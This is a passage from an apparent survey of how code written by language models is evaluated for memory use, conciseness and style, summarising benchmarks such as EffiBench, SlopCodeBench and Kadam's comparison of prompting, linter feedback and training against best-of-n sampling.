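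This may be why Rua and colleagues found no significant difference in memory use between 13 current models on 99 LeetCode problems. They compared each pair of models on the problems both had solved, and each model had a 49–51% chance of using less memory than another. The same programs differed more in speed, with a model's chance of being faster than another ranging from 39% to 62%.

On ten heavier programs, GPT-6 Astra led on memory use with 65%, but only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly. Ten programs are too few to detect smaller differences, so many of the other pairs may also differ.

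Other studies also found little difference in memory use. *Analyzing Prominent LLMs* (2025) compared ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini on LeetCode and found no significant difference in memory at any difficulty level, so its results give little support to its remark that ChatGPT manages memory more efficiently. When Sun and colleagues had models fix issues in real repositories, the memory readings for human and generated patches largely overlapped, and many were close to 20 MB.

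The original EffiBench results from 2024 show the problem most clearly. On the 210 problems that seven commercial models all solved, Huang and colleagues report average peak memory use of 66.90 to 66.99 MB, and each model's peak was on average 1.90 times that of the reference solution. Seven models are unlikely to have wasted almost exactly the same amount of memory, so the ratio probably comes from how the programs ran. For example, the generated programs may have loaded libraries that the reference solutions didn't. Their average running times were also nearly identical, at 0.37 to 0.39 seconds, so the same cause may have inflated EffiBench's time ratios of about 3.

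### Memory compared with expert solutions

In the full EffiBench results, GPT-4's correct programs used 1.92 times as much memory at their peak as the reference solutions. Their memory integral, which adds up memory use over the running time, was 6.36 times as large, mostly because the programs took 3.12 times as long to run.

The worst case that Huang and colleagues discuss has the same problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved a counting problem by filling a table with n × k entries, while the reference solution kept only two lists of about k entries. They report that the generated program had 70.62 times the reference's "memory usage", but this is a ratio of integrals of memory over time. None of the model's correct programs had peak memory more than 2.05 times the reference's, so most of the difference probably came from running time.

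Islam, Jonnala and colleagues (2025) compared 20 models on EffiBench in *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs*. They left out 110 of its 1,000 problems because even the reference solutions produced errors, and another 12 because the tests were inadequate. They describe their memory measure as average consumption over time, but its unit is MB-s, so it is memory use integrated over running time, which favours fast programs.

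EffiBench-X scores peak memory and the memory integral separately, each in the same way as running time. The best human results for time, peak and integral can come from different programs, so possibly no single human solution would score 100% on all three.

In C++, DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored 39.02% on time, 52.54% on peak memory and 32.23% on the integral. Its memory scores are low partly because only 54.41% of its programs worked. The table again divides each score by pass@1 to cover only the correct programs.

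| Model | Pass@1 | Time | Peak memory | Memory integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 54.41% | 71.7% | 96.6% | 59.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.12% | 81.1% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.06% | 53.5% | 93.2% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.88% | 33.3% | 98.4% | 20.0% |

When the programs worked, their peak memory use was close to that of the best human solutions, so the low peak scores in the original results come almost entirely from failures. The integral scores are much lower, mainly because the programs ran for longer. GPT-4o has the best peak score in the table and the worst integral score.

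GPT-4o's correct programs averaged 82.2% on the integral in Python and 20.0% in C++. As with running time, the Python interpreter's fixed overhead may explain part of the gap.

High peak scores don't prove that models are good at saving memory. EffiBench-X allows each program 1,024 MiB, and many of its problems may not require sparing use of memory. *BEST*, a newer benchmark, provides better evidence because its tasks do require it. It has 440 tasks divided into subtasks with different resource limits, and experts wrote reference solutions with different balances of speed and memory. The 50 models tested on it were especially weak at reducing memory use.

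### How much correct solutions vary

A model can write several correct solutions to the same task that use memory in different ways. Rajput and colleagues studied this with 11 models and two sets of contest problems. They generated five programs per problem at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

For each correct program, they recorded memory after every line it executed. They subtracted the first reading from all the readings, then replaced each one with the highest so far, which removes the temporary dips that garbage collection causes. Finally, they divided by the peak. For example, readings of 2, 5, 3, 9 and 4 MB become 0, 3, 3, 7 and 7 MB, and then 0, 0.43, 0.43, 1 and 1. To compare two programs, they stretched or compressed the curves in time to align them as closely as possible, and calculated the average gap between them. A gap of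 0 means the curves have the same shape, and the maximum is 1.

The gaps usually grew with temperature. On one set of problems, GPT-4o's average gap rose from 0.0042 to 0.0072 as the temperature went from 0 to 0.95, while its pass@1 rose from 0.68 to 0.80. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more problems and varied less, with gaps of 0.0026 and 0.0032.

A gap of 0.0072 is less than 1% of the peak, although Rajput and colleagues call the variation substantial. Most pairs of programs must have had very similar curves, even if a few differed a lot.

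The sampling method also affected the results. Taking readings every 0.1 milliseconds instead of after each line raised o4-mini's average gap by 46%, probably because the profiler picked up more brief changes from Python's memory management. Frequent sampling helps find a peak, but it can make two programs' memory curves look less alike than they are.

Because the method divides each curve by its peak, it does not measure how much memory the programs use. Two programs that need 10 MB and 10 GB have a gap of 0 if their memory use grows in the same pattern. Rajput and colleagues chose this approach because differences in peak depend heavily on the size of the test inputs. They suggest generating several correct programs and choosing one with stable memory behaviour. If the program has to run within a fixed memory limit, it would be simpler to choose the one with the lowest peak on realistically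 sized inputs.

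## Conciseness

"Concise" can mean that a program has few lines, little redundancy or few branches, or that it makes only a small change to an existing project. A program can have any one of these without the others. Boehm's definition, code without excessive information, is closest to low redundancy, which is the hardest of the four to compute because a tool has to work out which code could be removed.

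### Counting lines, tokens and branches

Here are two more functions for the pair-sum task.

```python
def guarded_set(a, k):
    if a is None:
        return False
    if len(a) == 0:
        return False
    seen = set()
    for x in a:
        if k - x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False

def unfinished(a, k):
    return False
```

`guarded_set` is the earlier `running_set` with two defensive checks at the top. The first check's condition is never met, because the task guarantees a list. The second's is met only for an empty list, for which the function would return False anyway. Deleting the four lines of checks would therefore not change any result. `unfinished` is a placeholder that gives the wrong answer for every list with a matching pair.

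The table compares five programs by source lines of code (SLOC), logical lines, tokens and cyclomatic complexity. Logical lines are statements, regardless of layout. Tokens are the smallest units of a program, such as names, operators and brackets. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, roughly its branches plus one. The table uses the tool Radon's method, which counts a loop inside an expression like any other loop.

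| Program | SLOC | Logical lines | Tokens | Cyclomatic complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `running_set` | 7 | 7 | 35 | 3 |
| `guarded_set` | 11 | 11 | 52 | 5 |
| `slice_search` | 2 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
| `whole_set` | 2 | 3 | 28 | 2 |
| `unfinished` | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

By SLOC, `slice_search` is less than a third as long as `running_set`, but it has only 14% fewer tokens. Most of the difference in lines comes from packing a loop and a test into one expression. Counting logical lines corrects for the semicolon in `whole_set`, but not for this packing. The token count is a better guide to how much a reader has to take in. However, some evaluators use a language model's tokenizer, which splits long names into several tokens, so their counts favour one-letter names.

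`guarded_set` ranks below `running_set` on all four measures. That is right here because its checks are redundant, but the ranking would be the same if they were necessary. In a function that receives untrusted data, a check that never fires during testing may still prevent a crash later. Whether a check is redundant depends on what callers can pass in, which none of these measures reflects.

`unfinished` has the lowest count in every column, so size scores need the correctness condition described earlier. The LiveCodeBench data also showed that passing and failing programs differ in length, though not in a consistent direction.

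Complexity has a different weakness, which is that it can be low even when code is long. A function that copies 60 fields from a form into a record, one per line, has more than 60 source lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 1, the lowest possible. It is very easy to follow, and a limit on function length would force somebody to split it for no good reason. Complexity may also add little to a plain size count. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions in which complexity metrics carried little information after controlling for size.

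SLOC and complexity both ignore comments, so neither measure changes if a program has ten comments that repeat the code or one that explains a strange workaround. Counting every physical line penalises both kinds of comment, although only the ten that repeat the code are excess.

### Redundant lines and small changes

An evaluator can measure redundancy more directly as the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. A long program with no waste then scores well. However, padding that this method doesn't detect lowers the share. If 80 of a program's 200 lines are counted as redundant, the share is 40%, and adding 200 useless lines that are neither duplicated nor match a listed pattern cuts it to 20%.

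Duplicate detectors also compare a project's code only with itself, so they miss code that repeats something in an outside library. Such repetition may be common. *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026) reports on new benchmarks in which agents wrote better code but reimplemented existing library functions in 73–100% of solutions.

For a patch, the usual measure is the number of lines added plus the number deleted. Small patches are easier to review, but this measure discourages clean-ups. In the earlier example of a tax rate copied into ten files, adding an eleventh copy changes one line, while moving the rate to a single shared place changes all ten files. The net change, lines added minus lines deleted, penalizes clean-ups less, but it is zero for a patch that deletes 500 lines and adds 500 different ones. How large a change is acceptable depends on the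 project, and FrontierCode (Lu et al.) had maintainers define what counts as mergeable in their own repositories.

### Agents extending their own code

Most benchmarks score a program once, so they can't detect code that gets worse with each new feature. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code, across 36 problems divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a command-line tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches that match the structure of code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes its first version for Python alone has to restructure it later or work around it.

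At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and the files it left behind, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent has to design the structure itself. The agent can't see the tests. Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models write Python, using a prompt that asked only for a program that meets the specification.

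They scored redundancy with a measure called verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines of code

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged, duplicated or both. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 60 flagged lines and 30 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is (60 + 30 − 10) / 200, or 0.40.

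Snorkel AI, which funded the benchmark, publishes some of the patterns on its leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*. One flags code that finds a minimum or maximum by hand instead of using Python's built-in functions. Another flags loops over `range(len(...))`, like the first loop of `nested_loops`, and recommends `enumerate`. Using `enumerate` would change the line without removing it, so verbosity partly measures style. The scores also depend on the rule set. The leaderboard lists 205 rules and gives GPT 5.5 a verbosity of 0.269, compared with 0.32 in the paper.

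The second measure, structural erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √SLOC

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Mass is calculated with the square root of a function's length, so that length doesn't dominate the result.

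The `main` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a resource-management tool shows how erosion grows. At the first checkpoint, it had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, so its mass was 13 × √38, or about 80. Suppose the only other function has 25 lines and a complexity of 4, for a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Erosion is then 80 / (80 + 20), or 0.80. By the eighth checkpoint, `main` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, for a mass of about 1,425. If the other function stayed the same, erosion would be 1,425 / (1,425 + 20), or about 0.99.

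The model replaced Python's standard tool for reading command-line options with its own loop. The loop repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options instead of using a helper function.

The cut-off at 10 can make erosion change sharply in small programs. If `main` had 38 lines and a complexity of 10, erosion in the two-function example would be 0. One more branch would raise it to 0.77. An agent could also reduce erosion to 0 by splitting the final `main` into eleven functions of at most nine branches each, without simplifying anything. Under the Boehm definition, that kind of fragmentation is also a fault.

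### Comparison with human repositories

No agent solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Verbosity rose in 75.5% of runs and erosion in 77%. The average number of highly complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories. Agents' code scored 2.3 times as high as human code for verbosity and 2.0 times as high for erosion. In an earlier version of the paper, which used 48 repositories, the ratio for verbosity was 2.2. The paper's other figures here come from the newer version.

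| Code | Checkpoints solved | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| All agent checkpoints | – | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human repositories | – | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Newer models don't always write more concise code. OpenAI's later models wrote much less verbose code than its earlier ones, but Anthropic's later models wrote slightly more verbose code. All the models in the paper are now several releases old.

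Only 18 of the 473 human-written repositories were more verbose than the average agent checkpoint. One of them, Hugging Face's `transformers` library, keeps a separate, largely duplicated implementation for each family of models. Popularity made little difference to verbosity. Projects with under 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.21, and those with over 10,000 averaged 0.19.

Still, 2.3 is probably not a fair measure of how much more redundant agents' code is. The researchers based the patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may catch agents' bad habits more reliably than people's. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the patterns flag 24.9% of GPT 5.5's lines and only 4.7% are duplicated, so most of its verbosity score comes from the patterns. The programs also differ, since the agents wrote new tools from a specification while most of the human code came from established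 projects. The erosion gap is better evidence of a real difference in structure because it doesn't depend on the patterns.

Human code also gets more verbose over time. Among 378 repositories with enough history, 68% ended up more verbose than they began, close to the agents' 75.5%. Erosion rose in 53% of the repositories. Agents' scores rose faster per step, but the rates aren't really comparable, because a step was a whole new feature for an agent and the gap between two randomly sampled commits for a repository.

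Sebastian (2026) describes a small check outside the benchmark in *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil. Many of Sebastian's own AI-written projects scored about as badly as the agents' code, with verbosity as high as 0.4 and erosion as high as 0.75.

It is less clear what these scores predict. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether each measure at one checkpoint correlated with the pass rate and cost of the next. Erosion had a correlation of −0.018 with the pass rate and 0.167 with cost. Line count correlated more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. These correlations don't prove that length makes later work harder, because programs grow as the problems get harder, and an agent has to pay more to read a longer program. But the practical value of the more elaborate measure is still unproven. Sebastian also found the change in line count surprisingly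 good at detecting sloppy code, but expects it to stop working once somebody optimises for it.

### The effect of asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried prompting agents to avoid needless checks, single-use variables, heavy nesting and oversized functions. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result for the plain prompt, then for this "anti-slop" prompt.

| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints solved | Cost per checkpoint |
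|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

With this prompt, GPT 5.5's verbosity fell almost to the human average of 0.19, and its erosion fell below the human average of 0.34. The main comparison with human code therefore reflects how agents write when nobody asks for quality. But part of the improvement may be superficial, because the prompt lists several habits that the measures penalise.

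GPT 5.5 also solved 18 checkpoints instead of 29. A second prompt, with instructions to plan first and refactor at the end, reduced verbosity and erosion less than the first and lowered the solve rate for all three models.

With the two prompts, code started out cleaner, but on average it still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The only exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which finished with better scores than it started with.

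### Shorter but denser

An earlier paper, *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2024), compared correct programs from seven models with the human-written reference solutions in HumanEval+. The generated programs typically had fewer lines but slightly higher cyclomatic complexity. Claude 3's code was both shorter and less complex, probably because it called library functions where other models wrote out the steps. Code can have fewer lines but more branches when a model packs loops and conditions into single expressions.

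Orlanski and colleagues cite Dou and colleagues for the claim that models favour verbose constructions over concise idioms. The comparison on HumanEval+ better supports another claim they make, that generated code is more complex per line.

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ greatly. HumanEval+'s reference solutions average 11.3 lines, which leaves little room for duplicated blocks or a bloated `main` function. The model also writes each function once and never has to modify it later. In *SlopCodeBench*, duplication nearly doubled over a run, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%. Most of the growth in verbosity therefore came from duplication, which a one-function benchmark can hardly detect.

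The studies also used different measures. Dou and colleagues compared line counts with a reference solution to the same task, while Orlanski and colleagues calculated what share of the code in unrelated programs was redundant. A short program can have a large redundant share, so both findings could be true of the same model.

The models' age is another likely factor. Dou and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and smaller models from 2023 and 2024, before long written reasoning became standard. But not all newer studies find longer code. *PROBE* (2026) found that generated programs were generally shorter than human ones, and less complex in every language tested except Python. *code_transformed* (2025) also found that every model's Python code was more complex than the human code, and suggests that models solve algorithmic problems better in C and C++. *SlopCodeBench* tested only Python,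 so its erosion figures may not apply to other languages.

*A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* (2025) concluded that generated and human code have similar inefficiencies overall. On present evidence, Python programs that agents have extended several times under a plain prompt tend to be too long, but single AI-generated functions generally are not.

### Developers' ratings of conciseness

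People can judge whether a line of code is worth having, but a counting tool can't. In 2024, GitHub published a randomised trial of its coding assistant, Copilot, in which developers rated conciseness directly. GitHub recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews, with or without Copilot, and received 202 valid submissions. Reviewers then rated the code without knowing which submissions involved Copilot.

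Reviewers in GitHub's study rated the Copilot group's code 4.16% more concise (p = 0.002), the largest of four differences in the ratings. The other differences were 3.62% for readability, 2.94% for reliability and 2.47% for maintainability. GitHub's text gives the range as 1–3%, which doesn't match its table.

The programs were almost the same length, averaging 84.3 lines with Copilot and 85.7 without. Reviewers may have rated the Copilot code as more concise because they noticed less repetition, which was one of the faults in their rubric. They may instead have liked the code in general and rated it higher on everything, as the similar gains on all four ratings suggest.

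According to Computing's *Does GitHub’s Copilot AI really “improve code quality”?*, the developer Dan Cîmpianu argued that the study's task was simplistic and probably well covered in the model's training data, and that the reviews weren't rigorous enough. TechRadar's *Code written by OpenAI and praised by GitHub* adds that he objected to the statistics and the experimental design. heise online's *AI assistants help developers to improve the quality of their code* found it unclear how GitHub arrived at the ratings.

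The choice of task seems to be the trial's most serious limitation for conciseness, because a standard web server of about 85 lines gives developers few chances to duplicate code or build needless layers. The participants also worked with a 2024 assistant and could trim its suggestions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that write whole programs alone.

Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot research claims code quality gains in addition to productivity* (2024) discusses the trial alongside a report by GitClear, a company that analyses code changes. GitClear found that added and copy-pasted code was growing relative to updated, deleted and moved code. GitHub replied that developers in other studies may have lacked the time or incentive to work on quality. That explanation would fit the results of the anti-slop prompt, but GitClear's figures cover code in general, so we can't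 tell from them how much of the change came from AI.

### Why generated code might be long

One proposed cause is training models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, training makes answers longer whether or not they get better. Kadam cites a study in which most of the gain in reward came from increased length.

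A second possible cause is a flaw in GRPO, a method for training models on problems with checkable answers. GRPO spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Kadam cites research showing that this makes answers longer, especially incorrect ones.

Both effects concern the length of the whole answer, including explanations and written reasoning. According to Kadam, neither study examined code quality directly, nor has anyone measured whether models that reason at length write longer programs; they could still write short ones.

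The training data may matter as well. *A Taxonomy of Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Python Code* found maintainability problems in 12.8% of programs from DeepSeek-Coder, which it describes as trained only on code. The rates were 20.73% for CodeGemma and 29.88% for CodeLlama, which were both also trained on ordinary text. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only three models and they differ in many other ways.

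Excess comments could have a separate cause. Dou and colleagues found more comments in incorrect programs than in correct ones. They suggest that models explain more when they are unsure, or that difficult code in the training data has more comments, so models write more of them on difficult tasks, where they also fail more often.

None of these explanations fits the *SlopCodeBench* results very well. A general preference for long answers should make code wordy from the first checkpoint, but it doesn't explain why duplication kept growing while the density of flagged patterns stayed about the same. A simpler explanation is that copying a working block and changing a few lines is less likely to break old features than restructuring the program. Sebastian points out that hidden tests give a clear training signal, while checking for sloppiness often takes human judgement. Training a model mainly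 to pass tests would do little to encourage the riskier clean-up, though this too is untested.

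## What happens when a model is pushed towards style or brevity

Only 70 of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed measured any quality besides correctness and the one they targeted. The share is low for every common approach, at 15 of 113 studies of prompting, 12 of 124 of feedback from tools and 15 of 124 of training.

Correctness gets more attention, but it is still missing from many reported successes. Kadam counted 561 results in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also rose in 257 of them, stayed about the same in 51, fell in 27 and varied between settings in 65. It was not reported for the other 161. These counts are rough, because a language model extracted them and a second human coder disagreed with about a fifth of the directions of change it recorded.

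### Ways to push a model

The easiest way to push a model towards style or brevity is to instruct it, for example to write clean, maintainable code. Another way is to use a feedback loop, in which a linter checks the program and the model revises it based on the linter's report, often over several rounds.

Training changes the model itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good code. In preference training, it learns from pairs of programs for the same task, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes programs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that score well.

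### Matching the number of calls

A feedback loop calls the model several times per task, so comparing it with a single attempt doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of extra attempts. Suppose a model writes four programs for a task without feedback, and a linter reports 9, 5, 4 and 2 findings. The average is 5, so keeping only the program with the fewest findings gives a 60% improvement.

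Kadam therefore compared each technique with best-of-n, which draws n programs and keeps the one ranked highest. The ranking rule first discards programs that fail the examples in the task description, then ranks the rest by a weighted total of findings from Pylint and two security tools, Bandit and Safety.

The experiment covered ten techniques, including best-of-n, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Kadam trained only the two Gemma models. When a technique, such as an instruction, needed only one call, Kadam used the remaining calls for more samples and applied the same ranking rule.

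The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B. The single attempt used one call, and everything else used four. Issues are SonarQube maintainability issues per 1,000 lines of code. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored readability and maintainability from 1 to 5. The contests took place after July 1, 2026. The speed score is EvalPerf's and is based on instruction counts.

| Technique | Issues | Judge | HumanEval+ | Contests | Speed |
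|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.52 | 3.74 | 96.06% | 27.68% | 78.11 |
| Quality instruction | 24.73 | 4.03 | 97.96% | 28.07% | 68.91 |
| Planning first | 23.56 | 4.03 | 85.56% | 30.60% | 78.52 |
| Analyser loop | 10.19 | 3.94 | 86.12% | 28.48% | 80.44 |
| Self-critique | 24.59 | 4.21 | 84.98% | 26.16% | 75.52 |
| Separate reviewer | 23.08 | 4.16 | 92.25% | 28.82% | 78.02 |
| Retrieved style guides and examples | 20.10 | 4.16 | 86.36% | 28.93% | 75.72 |
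| Best-of-four | 19.23 | 4.48 | 94.01% | 29.13% | 80.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.73 | 4.54 | 87.38% | 27.27% | 81.59 |
| Preference training | 15.08 | 4.51 | 85.47% | 28.02% | 81.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.93 | 4.51 | 88.34% | 28.11% | 78.86 |

Every technique left fewer issues than the single attempt. But best-of-four sampling also left 25–29% fewer across the four models, and on all four it left fewer issues than the instruction, planning, self-critique, the reviewer or retrieval. Sampling alone can therefore achieve most of what those five techniques seem to achieve.

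Best-of-four has an advantage in the issues column, because SonarQube's count includes findings from the tools that the ranking rule uses. Kadam also compared the techniques on the judge's score, two security benchmarks that run the code, and cognitive complexity, which penalises branches more when they are nested. If differences within the margin of error count as ties, best-of-four matched or beat each prompting, feedback and retrieval technique in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons.

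The budgets allowed an equal number of calls, but the compute used wasn't exactly equal. A critique can take more or fewer tokens than a program, and the analyser loop stopped early often enough to use only about 60% of its calls.

### Asking for better style

A single call involves no ranking, so it shows the effect of the instruction alone. On all four models, the quality instruction raised the number of issues per 1,000 lines by 3.99 to 7.11. The programs were also 9–14% longer, so the number of issues per program rose too, by 0.26 to 0.39. Asking for a plan first had a similar effect, while cognitive complexity and the judge's scores barely changed.

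One plausible reason, which Kadam didn't test, is that a model asked for quality adds helper functions, checks and documentation, giving an analyser more to flag. The plain prompts also already included each benchmark's own requirement, such as a naming style or a line limit, so the result is stronger evidence against adding a general request for quality to a specific requirement than against style instructions in general. The "anti-slop" prompt described earlier, which listed particular habits to avoid, did cut verbosity substantially.

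An older experiment tested a maintainability instruction in combination with other prompt elements. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, took 221 Python functions from open-source projects and wrote 32 prompts for each. The prompts covered every combination of five elements:

- a persona, telling the model to act as a developer who "follows best coding practices for maintainability"
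- two examples of an input and its expected output
- the function's signature (its name and parameters)
- a list of available packages
- a request to reason step by step

GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small each answered all 7,072 prompts three times. The persona led to slightly better code quality, measured by code smells and complexity, but slightly lower correctness. Examples and signatures raised correctness but added smells and complexity. GPT-4o's pass@1 ranged from 47.1% with only the request to reason to 57.5% with examples and a signature.

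This is only weak evidence of a trade-off between style and correctness. The persona's effect on correctness wasn't statistically significant for any of the three models. Khojah and colleagues also measured quality only for functions that passed their tests, so if a signature lets a model solve harder tasks, that alone could raise the average complexity of the measured code.

Few combinations of the elements significantly improved correctness or quality either. Adding the persona to the elements that raised correctness usually didn't give the benefits of both.

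*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) repeats part of the experiment and finds that structured prompts help GPT-4o less than they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes hurt. It leaves out the persona and measures only correctness, so whether a persona still improves style is an open question. It also cites an analysis of 7,583 code files from conversations with ChatGPT, which found no noticeable difference in maintainability between types of prompt.

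### Feeding back the linter's report

Kadam's analyser loop gives the model up to three findings per round, with security findings first. It keeps a revision only if the revision passes the examples in the task and has fewer findings. Compared with a single attempt, the loop cut maintainability issues per 1,000 lines by 61.3–63.5% on every model, far more than best-of-four did.

The judge rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points below best-of-four's, but higher than a single attempt's on three of the four. By the judge's standard, the loop improved the code, but less than drawing four programs and choosing one did. Two human raters, who scored a sample of programs without knowing which technique produced them, put the loop 0.14 points below best-of-four, which is within the margin of error of 0.26.

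Kadam based the loop on the work of Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*. They had GPT-4o write Python for 470 tasks and then revise each program for up to ten rounds. In each round, they marked some of the findings from Pylint and Bandit at the relevant lines of the code. They scored programs with a single number:

fitness = −(sum of the findings' weights) if the program passes every test, or −∞ if it fails any

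A security finding weighs between 10 and 30, and any other finding weighs 3. A new version replaces the old one if its fitness is at least as high. If both versions fail the tests, the one with the lower total weight is kept.

Blyth and colleagues ran the whole procedure five times, showing the model a different number of findings per round. The table gives the share of programs before and after.

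| Findings shown per round | With convention findings | With security findings | Passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.56% → 32.60% | 43.76% → 15.32% | 36.76% → 47.48% |
| 2 | 85.93% → 18.24% | 45.05% → 13.41% | 36.70% → 46.59% |
| 3 | 86.99% → 13.57% | 42.67% → 13.79% | 35.67% → 46.61% |
| 5 | 85.78% → 11.38% | 44.64% → 14.89% | 37.20% → 47.48% |
| All | 84.21% → 12.28% | 44.74% → 14.25% | 38.16% → 47.81% |

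Later accounts of this experiment give different pass rates because they quote different rows. Kadam, for example, cites the second row in one place and the last in another.

The pass rate rose by about ten points, but it would probably have risen even without a linter. GPT-4o had up to ten more attempts at each task, and when a program failed a test, the next prompt included details of the failure. The same tests produced the final score. The rise therefore doesn't show that tidier code is more correct.

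The style results have a similar weakness. Pylint supplied both the feedback and the score, the acceptance rule mostly prevented the total from getting worse, and the experiment had no independent measure of readability. The results still show that GPT-4o could fix most of what Pylint reported, including 83% of missing module descriptions.

Blyth and colleagues found that revisions also introduced nearly a thousand new violations of coding conventions and 189 new syntax errors across all the runs. Most programs stopped improving after three or four rounds of revision.

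One of the paper's examples shows how a fix can remove an analyser's warning but break the program. The original function builds a database query by inserting a table's name into a string, which Bandit flags as a security risk. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, as in `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?`. Placeholders are the standard fix for values, but SQLite doesn't accept one for a table name, so the query always fails.

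This may be a common problem. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, found that when a static analysis alert contradicts the task, models tend to follow the alert and break the program. They recommend removing such alerts before they reach the model.

### Effects on correctness

Kadam's loop checked revisions against only the public examples and kept the grading tests hidden. Correctness on HumanEval+ was lower than with a single attempt for three of the four models. It fell by 6.17 points for Claude Opus 5.5, 9.94 for Gemma 4 31B and 5.05 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but rose by 3.59 for gpt-oss-120b.

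Techniques other than linter feedback also caused such losses. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B both solved about 96% of the tasks on a single attempt and did worse with planning, self-critique, a reviewer or retrieval. But both did slightly better with the quality instruction.

On the contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique changed any model's score by more than the margin of error, which was about six points. A small loss could have gone undetected, but losses of 8 to 11 points, like those that seven techniques caused for Gemma 4 31B on HumanEval+, would have been detected.

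Kadam gives two possible explanations. One is contamination. If a model has memorised a HumanEval+ solution, its first answer is probably right, and asking it to plan or revise may lead it away from that answer. It can't have memorised solutions to the new contests, so this risk doesn't arise there.

The other explanation is that a model starting at 96% has little room to improve and many working programs to break. If a revision breaks 10% of working programs and repairs 4% of broken ones, a model that starts at 96% loses 9.6 points, gains less than 0.2 and falls to about 87%. A model that starts at 28% loses 2.8 points, gains 2.9 and stays at about 28%. These invented rates give scores close to Gemma 4 31B's actual results with the loop, 86.12% and 28.48%, without assuming any memorisation.

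The contest results don't show which of the two explanations is right, but the DeepSWE results are some evidence for the second. DeepSWE's tasks came out after Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff, so memorisation shouldn't matter, and Opus solves most of them. With the loop, Opus's score fell from 75.17% to 66.24%. Planning, self-critique and retrieval also lowered it by more than the margin of error.

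Kadam also ran the loop on DeepSWE with nine more models. The loop scored lower than a single attempt for 11 of the 13 models, and 2.5 points lower on average across all 13. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and they aren't independent because all the models attempted the same 113 tasks. But they suggest that repeated revision slightly reduces correctness, at least on tasks the model can already solve.

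On both Gemma models, best-of-n's HumanEval+ score fell as it drew more programs. The ranking rule can test programs only on the public examples. A program that ignores a rare case can pass those and also have fewer lines for a linter to flag, and the rule is more likely to select such a program when it has more to choose from. A new technique therefore needs to beat best-of-n on style without scoring lower than a single attempt on correctness.

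### Effects on speed

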